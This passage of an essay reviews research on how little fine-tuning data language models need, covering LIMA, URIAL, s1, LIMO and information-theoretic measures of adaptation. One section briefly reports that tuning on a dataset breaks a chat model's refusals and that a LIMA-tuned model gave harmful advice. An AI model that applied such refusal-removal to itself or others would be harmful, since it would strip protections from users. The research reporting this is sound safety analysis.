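
- **End the answer.** The score of the token that ends a response starts at zero and rises steadily with the response's length. After 100 tokens it is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times more likely than it would otherwise be.
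- **Change 15 tokens.** Angle brackets and other template symbols get negative scores, as do "I", "We", "What" and "should". New lines, bullet points, heading marks and exclamation marks get a score of 1.
- **Avoid repetition.** Every token that has already appeared loses 1.5.

None of the rules depends on what the user asked. The researchers penalised "I", "We" and "should" because base models often began mistaken refusals with them. The new lines and bullet points make the layout people expect from an assistant more likely.

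With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons with the LIMA-tuned version, about as many as after training on 1,000 mathematics problems. Removing the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing the third lowered it to 14.3%. The third rule is similar to the repetition penalty in URIAL's decoding settings, which may help explain why Zhao and colleagues' base model did so well with no examples.

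The rules partly answer the objection about chess programs, because they specify which tokens to change and how in a few dozen lines of code, at least well enough to win a quarter of the time. But people still had to find the rules by studying what base models got wrong and adjusting the scores using 56 practice requests. The answers were also mediocre. Hewitt and colleagues printed three without selecting them for quality, and thought only one, an explanation of kickball, was really good. For the question about the states' names, the model gave a short introduction to the United States.

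### Format without understanding

An older experiment suggests caution about what counts as following instructions. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained Google's 770-million-parameter T5 model on Super-Natural Instructions, the collection that supplied a few of LIMA's examples. Each task comes with a written definition and worked examples. In some runs, they cut the definition down to a list of permitted answers, or removed it if the task had no such list. In others, they gave worked examples with wrong answers.

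Models trained with the stripped definitions scored almost the same as models trained with the full ones. Wrong examples also made little difference, as long as the model had no more than 50 training items per task.

Kung and Peng then looked at why tuning improved results. On classification tasks, the untuned model gave one of the permitted answers only 27% of the time and was right 13% of the time. After training on a single item per task, it gave a permitted answer 97% of the time and was right 43% of the time. A program that picked a permitted answer at random was right 42.6% of the time. So nearly all of the improvement could have come from learning the form of an answer and guessing.

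This is a warning about benchmarks with few possible answers, and it applies less to Hewitt and colleagues' results. A model can't produce an explanation of kickball by guessing. It has to take the subject from the request, even if its training never included a request. Kung and Peng also saw signs of a model using its prompt when they tested Alpaca, a larger model whose training covered open-ended requests. Removing the definitions from its prompts lowered its score on tasks that required writing from 44.4 to 34.8, on a measure of overlap with reference answers, so Alpaca was using information in the definitions. They noted that pretrained models might already understand instructions to some degree, but their experiments did not examine this.

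## What do more examples add?

Most of the evidence that small datasets are enough comes from people or model judges who compared whole answers. But on tests with a right answer, such as mathematics, coding and two-step questions, models kept improving with more examples long after their answers had started to look right.

### Scores that keep rising

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Mohit Raghavendra, Vaskar Nath and Sean Hendryx measured what more examples add. They used base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, because developers had probably tuned the released chat versions on similar tasks already. For each task, they tuned a model on 100 examples, then on 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, or as many as the dataset contained.

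The scores roughly followed a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A large b means extra examples add little. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K's school math problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the score by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.09, and using ten times as much data multiplies it by about 1.35.

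The table gives the scores that the fitted curves predict for Llama-3-8B.

| Training data | Test | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 36% | 48% | 62% (7,500) |
| SubQA | two-step questions | 21% | 28% | 32% (2,700) |
| Conifer | checkable constraints (IFEval) | 46% | 56% | 64% (5,000) |
| Dolly | checkable constraints (IFEval) | 38% | 43% | 49% (15,000) |
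| StarCoder Self-Align | programming (HumanEval+) | 33% | 36% | 40% (10,000) |

Returns diminish quickly. In mathematics, going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 12 points, and the next 6,500 examples add 14. The kind of example also matters. Conifer's requests are full of explicit constraints, like those in the test, and 1,000 of them help more than all 15,000 of Dolly's general requests.

The curves describe only the range that the researchers tested. The one for GSM8K would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, which is impossible.

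A bigger problem is that the researchers always trained for three passes through the data, so a larger dataset also meant more training. With their batch sizes, training on 100 examples involved about 150 weight updates, 1,000 involved 375, and 7,500 involved about 1,400. Moon and colleagues had found that three passes through 1,000 examples leave a model undertrained. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from longer training, which requires no human effort.

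All three researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells labelled data and benefits if developers believe that more of it helps. But GSM8K is public, so anyone can repeat the main experiment. To check whether Llama-3-8B had seen the test questions in pretraining, the researchers also tried the tuned models on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and saw the same trend.

### Answers that look right and are wrong

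Raghavendra and colleagues studied what the extra examples taught by collecting the wrong answers of Llama-3 models tuned on no examples, 100, 1,000 and the whole dataset. They used GPT-4o to check each answer for mistakes in format, reasoning and arithmetic. The training answers followed a fixed format, splitting a problem into smaller questions, answering each and then giving the result. Mistakes in this format levelled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the data grew.

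The researchers also reported that a model's total mistakes tracked its reasoning mistakes more closely than its format mistakes. The separate counts are better evidence. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison because it rests on four versions of each model, and because a wrong answer in the correct format almost has to contain a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic.

In their comparison with LIMA, Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of the test problems after tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 GSM8K problems. But GPT-4o, using the judging instructions from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-tuned model's only 0.24% of the time. Since the LIMA-tuned model solved only 14.7% of the problems, GPT-4o must have preferred a wrong answer from it in at least 69.7% of all comparisons.

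The layout of the answers probably affected GPT-4o's judgments. GSM8K's solutions are terse lines of arithmetic, while LIMA's examples train a model to explain things at length. On the two-step questions, where the task-specific examples used ordinary sentences, the task-tuned model was right more often (36% to 21%) and also won more often (57% to 20%). So a model judge isn't always this misleading, but readers can't tell from a win rate alone whether it is.

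These results count against a stronger claim than the one Zhou and colleagues made. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* restates the hypothesis as the claim that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining and that a few examples can bring it to its best performance on a given task. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" and made no claim about any particular task. It is also hard to tell whether a model that solves more problems after tuning has learned to reason better or to use an ability it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities, and later researchers tried to separate them by measuring how much information tuning adds.

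The researchers also tested whether tuning can add knowledge. They listed 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote two questions about each. One was about the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

After training on the new facts, the base model answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the two-step ones. A copy that had first practised on older two-step questions answered 81% and 55%. When the researchers put the relevant fact in the prompt instead, the practised model answered 71% of the two-step questions, compared with 48% for a model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 34% for the base model. The practised model had an advantage because it had already seen many questions of exactly this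 form, but the practice helped it use the new facts even though it included none of them.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner

A year earlier, researchers at Berkeley had found a similar gap between how answers look and whether they are correct. In 2023, many developers were tuning open models on text written by ChatGPT and reporting results nearly as good as ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, with GPT-2 and with LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their main dataset contained roughly 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and about 37,000 answers from other public sources.

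The results looked excellent at first. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. Their ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added more data.

The models learned to copy ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did the same 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, it did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before this training and 99% after only 20 million tokens. In one example, when asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but everything it said about the differences was wrong.

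Imitation did not improve scores on benchmarks of knowledge and programming. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The broad conversations made both models worse, and the 6,000 targeted examples closed more than half of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT. Both results may partly be another effect of format. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference, so a model trained to chat loses marks when it phrases correct answers at length, and training on two-word answers raises scores.

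Gudibande and colleagues agreed with Zhou and colleagues that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, so they thought imitation had little to offer. Moving to a larger base model raised scores far more than adding imitation data did. They also warned that training a model to repeat facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. Their results support the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about knowledge, but they weaken the evidence from the preference studies that made small datasets look sufficient. Without expertise or a lot of time, even careful crowd workers can't easily tell that a confident, well-organised answer about an algorithm is false.

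### What changing the final layer can do

A shallow change seems to achieve the most in safety. By retraining only a model's final layer, Chen and colleagues recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics, 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and all of the gain on two tests of harmful and toxic output. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 66% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while the chat version and the restyled model gave none.

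After tuning on LIMA's examples, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 84% of the time, more often than before any tuning. URIAL's prompt brought the figure down to 7%. Refusals make up a tiny share of LIMA's examples but a third of URIAL's, so the LIMA-tuned model mostly learned to do as users ask.

The comparison isn't quite fair to either method. Chen and colleagues trained the final layer on about 3,100 questions from the same four collections they used for testing, while LIMA and URIAL had no such training. AdvBench is also a fairly easy test because its requests are openly harmful. A model could pass AdvBench and still explain how to sedate a neighbour's dog, as LIMA did.

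Two further experiments suggest that refusing is a shallow skill in these models. Chen and colleagues extracted a small correction to the token probabilities from the 7-billion-parameter chat model and applied it to the 13-billion-parameter base model, whose rate of harmful answers fell from 80% to zero. They then tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat model on a dataset known to break its refusals, which raised its rate from zero to 96%. Adding the correction lowered the rate to 8%. Refusing is therefore easy to remove as well as restore, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

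### Hard mathematics from 1,000 examples

By the end of 2024, the evidence seemed to show that a few examples could teach style and refusals, but that reasoning needed many more. Two projects in early 2025 challenged this distinction.

OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to build o1-preview, a model that writes out a long train of thought before it answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get a similar result. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics competitions, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They dropped badly formatted questions and any that a Qwen2.5 model could already solve. They then sampled 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those for which Gemini had written longer reasoning.

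For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even strong models often failed. The solutions to these problems came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The researchers kept solutions with correct answers, studied them together to see what the good ones had in common, and used rules and a language model to pick the best one for each problem.

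Both groups tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 500 competition problems of MATH500, and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA.

| | s1: before | s1: after | LIMO: before | LIMO: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | – | 1,000 | – | 817 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 79.4% | 94.8% |
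| GPQA | 49.0% | 56.6% | 48.0% | 66.7% |

The "before" columns describe the same model, yet its AIME scores differ by ten points. Sampling may account for this. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer for each of the test's 30 problems, so each answer was worth more than three points, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 answers per problem. The improvements from tuning are much too large to be explained this way. Both tuned models also beat o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their score further, to 56.7%, with a method they called budget forcing. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work.

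More data of the same kind hardly helped. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples, the model scored 53.3% on AIME. Their confidence interval for the difference from the 1,000 chosen examples runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so a sizeable benefit remains possible. Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 50.2%. With 100,000 shorter solutions from another collection, NuminaMath, it scored 6.5%, well below its score before training. The LIMO abstract uses this 6.5% as its baseline and reports a rise "from 6.5% to 57.1%". Measured from the untouched model, the rise is still about 41 points.

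Both groups explained their results much as Zhou and colleagues had explained LIMA, saying that the model had been exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that the examples showed it how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which draws on the s1 project, repeats this interpretation without testing it independently.

A language model graded s1's training answers and marked only 53.6% as correct, so the examples can't have worked mainly by teaching correct mathematics. But the choice of examples mattered more than it had for LIMA. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7% on AIME, and training on 1,000 spread evenly over subjects gave 26.7%, no better than the model scored before this tuning.

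The source of the solutions also mattered. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write new reasoning for the same 1,000 questions. On AIME 2025, a newer exam, the score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. This matched the 49.6% scored by DeepSeek's own version of the Qwen model, which was trained on 800,000 examples. The s1 paper had left open whether 1,000 examples could match that model.

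Both datasets are larger than their number of examples suggests. The 207 geometry and number theory questions in s1 come with about 1.1 million tokens, more than all of LIMA. Both projects also started with a model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and most or all of their solutions came from models that others had put a lot of effort into training.

### New examples or more practice

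Later work has confirmed that training on a small set of worked solutions can be very effective, and has also shown that this approach has limits. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models with no instruction tuning, keeping the number of weight updates fixed and varying the number of different examples. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after training on 51,200 examples once each, and 39% after training on 1,600 examples 32 times each. Two Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

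These experiments are direct evidence for the worry about the power law in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, because a model that needed more training often didn't need more examples.

Part of the advantage of repetition came from learning to finish an answer. After one pass through 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B finished its answer 24% of the time and otherwise ran out of space. After 32 passes through a smaller set, it finished about 89% of the time. A model that runs out of space can't give a final answer, so much of what looked like better reasoning was learning to end the response, the simplest of Hewitt and colleagues' three rules. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. They suggested that tuning may bring out abilities more than it creates them, though they described the benefit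 of repetition as an open problem.

New examples helped when a good model wrote them. Olmo3-7B averaged 26.1% after 16 passes over 400 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 35.5% after 16 passes over 1,600. With solutions from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same increase raised the score only from 20.6% to 20.8%. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) also reports that models trained on solutions by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b consistently did better than models trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

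The best case for very large datasets comes from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), whose team included two of the s1 researchers. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million examples written by another model, QwQ-32B. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, a little above the 50.0% that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had reached with s1's 1,000 revised examples. The same 7-billion-parameter model did worse when the team trained it on the s1 and LIMO datasets instead.

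Dataset size only partly explains the higher scores. Scores for successive datasets on AIME 2025 rose from 12.7% with 17,000 examples to 25.3% with 114,000, 38.7% with a million and 53.3% with 1.2 million. In the last step, the score rose almost 15 points with only a fifth more data, because Guha and colleagues had by then run over 1,000 experiments on where to find questions and which model should answer them. They did find that enlarging the dataset by collecting up to 16 different answers to each question gave significant gains, but that filtering out bad answers did not.

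*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning examples matter more than their number, and that adding more can do harm. That seems right for a strong model trained on a few thousand well-chosen examples, but it fits less well with the results of training a smaller model on a million.

### Does a stronger base model explain the difference?

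These results may differ because Qwen2.5 had learned much more mathematics than Llama during pretraining. Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same design and number of parameters as the newer Qwen model, but its pretraining data didn't contain as much good material on mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model.

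This is strong evidence that the starting model matters, but it doesn't show that pretraining is the reason. Alibaba had instruction-tuned both models before Ye and colleagues used them, and the newer one may have been trained on much more mathematics at that stage. Ye and colleagues also didn't report the older model's scores before training, so nobody can tell how much the 817 examples helped it.

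Raghavendra and colleagues avoid the first problem by starting from base models. In their results, Llama-3-8B scores 36% on GSM8K after 100 examples, while Llama-2-7B scores only 22% after 7,500, so better pretraining helped more than a 75-fold increase in tuning data.

Extra examples still help stronger base models. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds about 13 points for Llama-3-8B and 15 points for the much larger Llama-3-70B. The stronger model starts higher and still gains at least as much, until it gets close to a perfect score. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes models with up to 3 billion parameters that didn't consistently benefit from long reasoning examples and learned more from short ones. A dataset like s1 may only work on a model that can already follow the reasoning in it.

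The examples differ as much as the models do. A GSM8K solution takes a few lines, so a model that imitates it has to reach the answer in a few lines too. The solutions in s1 and LIMO run to thousands of tokens and show a model trying an approach, reconsidering it and checking the result. A model that learns to do this can work for much longer before it answers, which can raise its score even if no single step improves. Learning to check its work would count as better reasoning under Raghavendra and colleagues' definitions, though Zhou and colleagues could reasonably call it a format.

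## How much information does adaptation take?

It is hard to settle whether checking one's work is a skill or a format because nobody has defined either word. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that needs neither. They asked how long a computer program has to be to do a task well if it can use a pretrained model that doesn't count towards its length. If a very short program is enough, the model must already contain most of what the task requires.

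### Task complexity

In this framework, a task consists of inputs that occur with certain probabilities and a rule for scoring the outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are school mathematics problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. Two lengths then matter:

C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

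C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read a model's weights, θ

A program that solves 90% of GSM8K from scratch has to understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. With a good model available, it may only have to load the model and add a short prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

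I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no principled way to decide how small C(T_δ | θ) must be or how high the score should be, so they plotted score against length without setting a threshold.

Nobody can compute either length exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. A working program of 5,000 bits shows that the complexity is at most 5,000 bits, but a 500-bit program might also work.

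Upper bounds are good evidence that C(T_δ | θ) is small, but showing that C(T_δ) is large would take a lower bound, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure I(T_δ; θ). For mathematics problems written in English, it seems safe to assume that a program without a model would be long. The assumption is less obvious for tests like IFEval, where some rules only require lowercase letters or no commas.

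### How prompts and datasets become programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python. They measured a program's length as the size of the script plus any data it loads, not counting Python's libraries. One kind of program stores a compressed prompt and puts it in front of every question. Another stores compressed training examples and tunes the model on them before answering the questions. A third stores an adapter, usually at 16 bits per weight. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves.

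The model itself compresses the text. With arithmetic coding, a token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. This number of bits is the same loss used in instruction tuning, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space.

A program can store training examples in compressed form and decode them one batch at a time, tuning the model on each batch and using the updated model to decode the next. Later batches take fewer bits to store if the model has learned to predict them. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain this procedure as a message between two people who have identical copies of a model. One person sends the training answers in this code, and the other trains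 on each as it arrives. Both end up with the same tuned model without sending any weights.

### What the programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues experimented on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, and two sizes of Olmo3, from the Allen Institute for AI. They used the version of each model from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without help, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems.

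| Pretrained model | Test | Program length, in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million | 67.6% |
| SmolLM3 | GSM8K | 50 billion | 58.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million | 68.5% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |

Olmo3-7B scored 22.6 without help on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation. On IFEval, all three models scored best with programs somewhat longer than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes).

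The 4,358-bit program is 545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph of plain text. Most of it is ordinary Python. The scripts for prompting and for training on a few examples take up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits, which leaves about 650 to 1,500 bits for the text that adapts the model. The total could easily double or halve in another programming language, so the exact number means little. Still, it is striking that fewer than 200 bytes of compressed text could raise the score so much.

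Prompts generally gave the best scores among the shortest programs, compressed training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried storing a few examples with weights that controlled how strongly each affected the model. This didn't improve on the other methods, and they couldn't tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or whether this method was a poor one.

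Other researchers have found similarly small changes effective. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 look like a very loose upper bound. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits, so this is about the length of a program that stores every weight of the tuned model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed GSM8K training data at about 30 million bits. A program less than a thousandth as long could store that data and repeat the training to get the same weights.

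They make this argument against earlier work that compressed the effect of tuning to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, that would still take 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the training data. The argument should also apply to their own largest figure.

### The same tests after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B after the developers' own post-training. The best scores rose. For SmolLM3, they went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored hardly any better. Reaching the best scores with the pretrained Olmo3-7B had required programs of 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, so the necessary length fell by a factor of 500 to 2,500.

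Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. They may be right, but the developers had included training data for both tests in post-training, and a model that has practised a task needs little further help with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop.

The definition also doesn't count the information that went into the weights the short programs start from. Post-training used 37.5 billion different tokens for SmolLM3 and 45 billion tokens for Olmo3.

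### LIMA in bits

LIMA's training set has about 750,000 tokens. To convert them to bits, one needs a compression rate, which depends on how well the model predicts the text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by an AI company that studied adapters, gives a typical loss of about 1 bit per token for language model datasets. At that rate,

750,000 tokens × 1 bit per token = 750,000 bits ≈ 94 kilobytes

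The true rate for LIMA is probably higher. *QuAILoRA* (2024) reports an average perplexity of about 3.3 for tuned LLaMA models on four instruction datasets, which is log₂ 3.3, or 1.7 bits per token. At that rate, LIMA would take 1.3 million bits. A rough upper figure is 2.6 bits per token, or about 2 million bits in total. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) shows that the pretraining loss of LLaMA 65B, LIMA's base model, was above 2.6 bits per token only during the first tenth of training.

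LIMA as a program is thus between 750,000 and 2 million bits long. The 15 passes through the data add almost nothing to its length, because the program can store the examples once and loop over them. The program is at least 170 times as long as the shortest GSM8K program in the table, about as long as the one that scored 78.4%, and 7.5% to 20% of the 10 million bits at which IFEval scores levelled off. These comparisons are loose because LIMA was tested on human preference, and nobody has measured how preference scores change with program length.

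Most of those bits probably have little to do with being an assistant. To reproduce a wikiHow article exactly, the program has to store every detail, including ones the model will never use again. Thinking Machines likewise point out that the total loss on a first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the information a model needs to memorise it, and overstates the information it needs to do well on new text.

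Donoway and colleagues tried to separate the useful part. Their measure, excess description length, is

excess = bits to store the training answers during the first pass − bits the finished model would need for the same number of new answers

If the training answers are random, the model learns nothing that helps with new ones, and the expected excess is zero. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a related quantity is an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained weights.

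This measure is awkward for LIMA, because the model's predictions of unseen text got worse during training while its answers improved. Donoway and colleagues note that the excess can become negative when training continues past the point where those predictions are best. LIMA might therefore seem to have absorbed very little information, or less than none, despite its better answers. Task complexity avoids this problem because it uses the score on the task itself.

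### Do the answers to earlier critics work?

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* challenged the hypothesis by showing that scores keep rising as the number of examples grows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition allows for this because it includes the target score. A short program may reach 78% on GSM8K even if reaching 95% would take a far longer one.

This reply is consistent with the critics' evidence, since both of their curves show that higher scores require more examples or more bits. But the new version is hard to refute because it specifies neither a length nor a score. The same curve can support calling adaptation superficial if 72% is good enough, but not if the target is 95%.

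Chen and colleagues defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model gains when only its final layer changes, and concluded that reasoning requires more than superficial knowledge. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the final layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were long and scored poorly. They saw no reason to limit the term "superficial" to changes in that layer.

They are right about the length. The final layer of Llama-2-7B, the model Chen and colleagues used, has about 131 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. But Chen and colleagues were asking how much of the improvement could come from style alone. A short prompt contains few bits, yet it can make a model use all its layers to work through a problem step by step, which is more than restyling an answer it already had. So very little information can switch on reasoning that depends on much more than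 the final layer.

*Bits That Count*, from the same 2026 conference as the task complexity work, supports that last point. It applies excess description length to several model families and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

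### Few bits can take many labels

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program and leave out the search that produced it. A short program can take a long search to find. A six-digit safe combination takes only 20 bits to write down, but somebody who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations.

For prompts and compressed training examples, the omission is fairly small, because the program contains the examples. The 4,358-bit program has room for only a few. An adapter contains none of the examples it was trained on, however many there were. The GSM8K adapters were all trained on MetaMath, an expanded version of the GSM8K training set with 395,000 examples.

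IFEval has no training set, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues made one. They started with 15,000 IFEval-style requests from the Tülu 3 data. A version of Olmo3-32B already trained on these requests with reinforcement learning wrote ten answers to each. After removing wrong and duplicate answers, they had about 37,000 examples. The best IFEval programs, at a little over 10 million bits, therefore relied on these model-written examples and on a checker that had graded about 150,000 answers.

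*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes, or 208 bits) raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the paper also lists a score of 88.2%, taken from earlier work, for the model before this training. On the harder MATH500 problems, training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%.

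Morris and colleagues found the 13 numbers for GSM8K by using reinforcement learning on all 7,500 training problems. The model answered each problem four times in each of three passes, and a program compared every answer with the correct one. They therefore used 90,000 graded answers to learn 208 bits, not counting the runs used to choose a learning rate.

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs many grades because each one contains little information. Thinking Machines estimate that a model learns at most about one bit from each graded answer, however long the answer is. An average LIMA demonstration contains 750 bits, assuming one bit per token, but nothing in it marks which bits matter. Morris and colleagues think this is why imitating demonstrations needs larger changes to the weights. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions, the model scored only 83%.

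| Result | Length, in bits | Data used to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: 91% on GSM8K | 208, not counting code | 7,500 problems and 90,000 graded answers |
| LIMA | 750,000 to 2 million | 1,000 demonstrations |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues: best IFEval scores | over 10 million | up to 37,000 model-written examples |

LIMA's dataset had the fewest examples, but it was still thousands of times longer than the result of Morris and colleagues. Donoway and colleagues point out that if a model is unsure which of many rules to follow, one well-chosen example may rule out all but one. If there were 1,024 equally likely rules, this would remove 10 bits of uncertainty. For instance, "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both true answers to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example may be enough to show which kind is wanted.

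There is one firm connection between bits and labels, which concerns how far a result can be trusted. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems. If the researchers sample many answers to each problem, then with 95% confidence

drop in accuracy ≤ √((B ln 2 + 2 ln B + ln 40) / 2m)

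where B is the length of the compressed change to the weights in bits and m is the number of training problems. For a change of 208 bits, about 7,900 problems are enough to guarantee a drop of no more than ten percentage points, close to the 7,500 in GSM8K. For a change of 750,000 bits, the formula asks for 26 million. These numbers are what a guarantee requires, and a model may generalise well with far fewer. The guarantee also holds only for new problems of the same kind.

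Zhu and colleagues used between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems in each of four subjects. They first trained a large adapter and then taught a tiny one to imitate it, because only the information in the final change counts in the formula, not the search that produced it. The accuracy they could guarantee was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the tiny adapters' measured accuracy.

In all this work on reinforcement learning, grading took little effort because a program could do it. A person spending one minute on each response would need 1,500 hours to produce the 90,000 grades that Morris and colleagues used to train their 208 bits.

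## Do small datasets rest on human work done earlier?

Morris and colleagues needed no human graders because GSM8K comes with an answer key, which people had written for OpenAI in 2021. Most small datasets rely on earlier human work. Some contain responses from models that other companies had tuned with human labels, and all of them depend on a base model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The small counts are misleading if each new project has to pay for that work again, but much less misleading if it can use the work for free.

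### A loop that starts from 175 tasks

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tried to make an instruction dataset with almost no human writing. They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. A version of GPT-3 without instruction tuning wrote the rest over repeated rounds.

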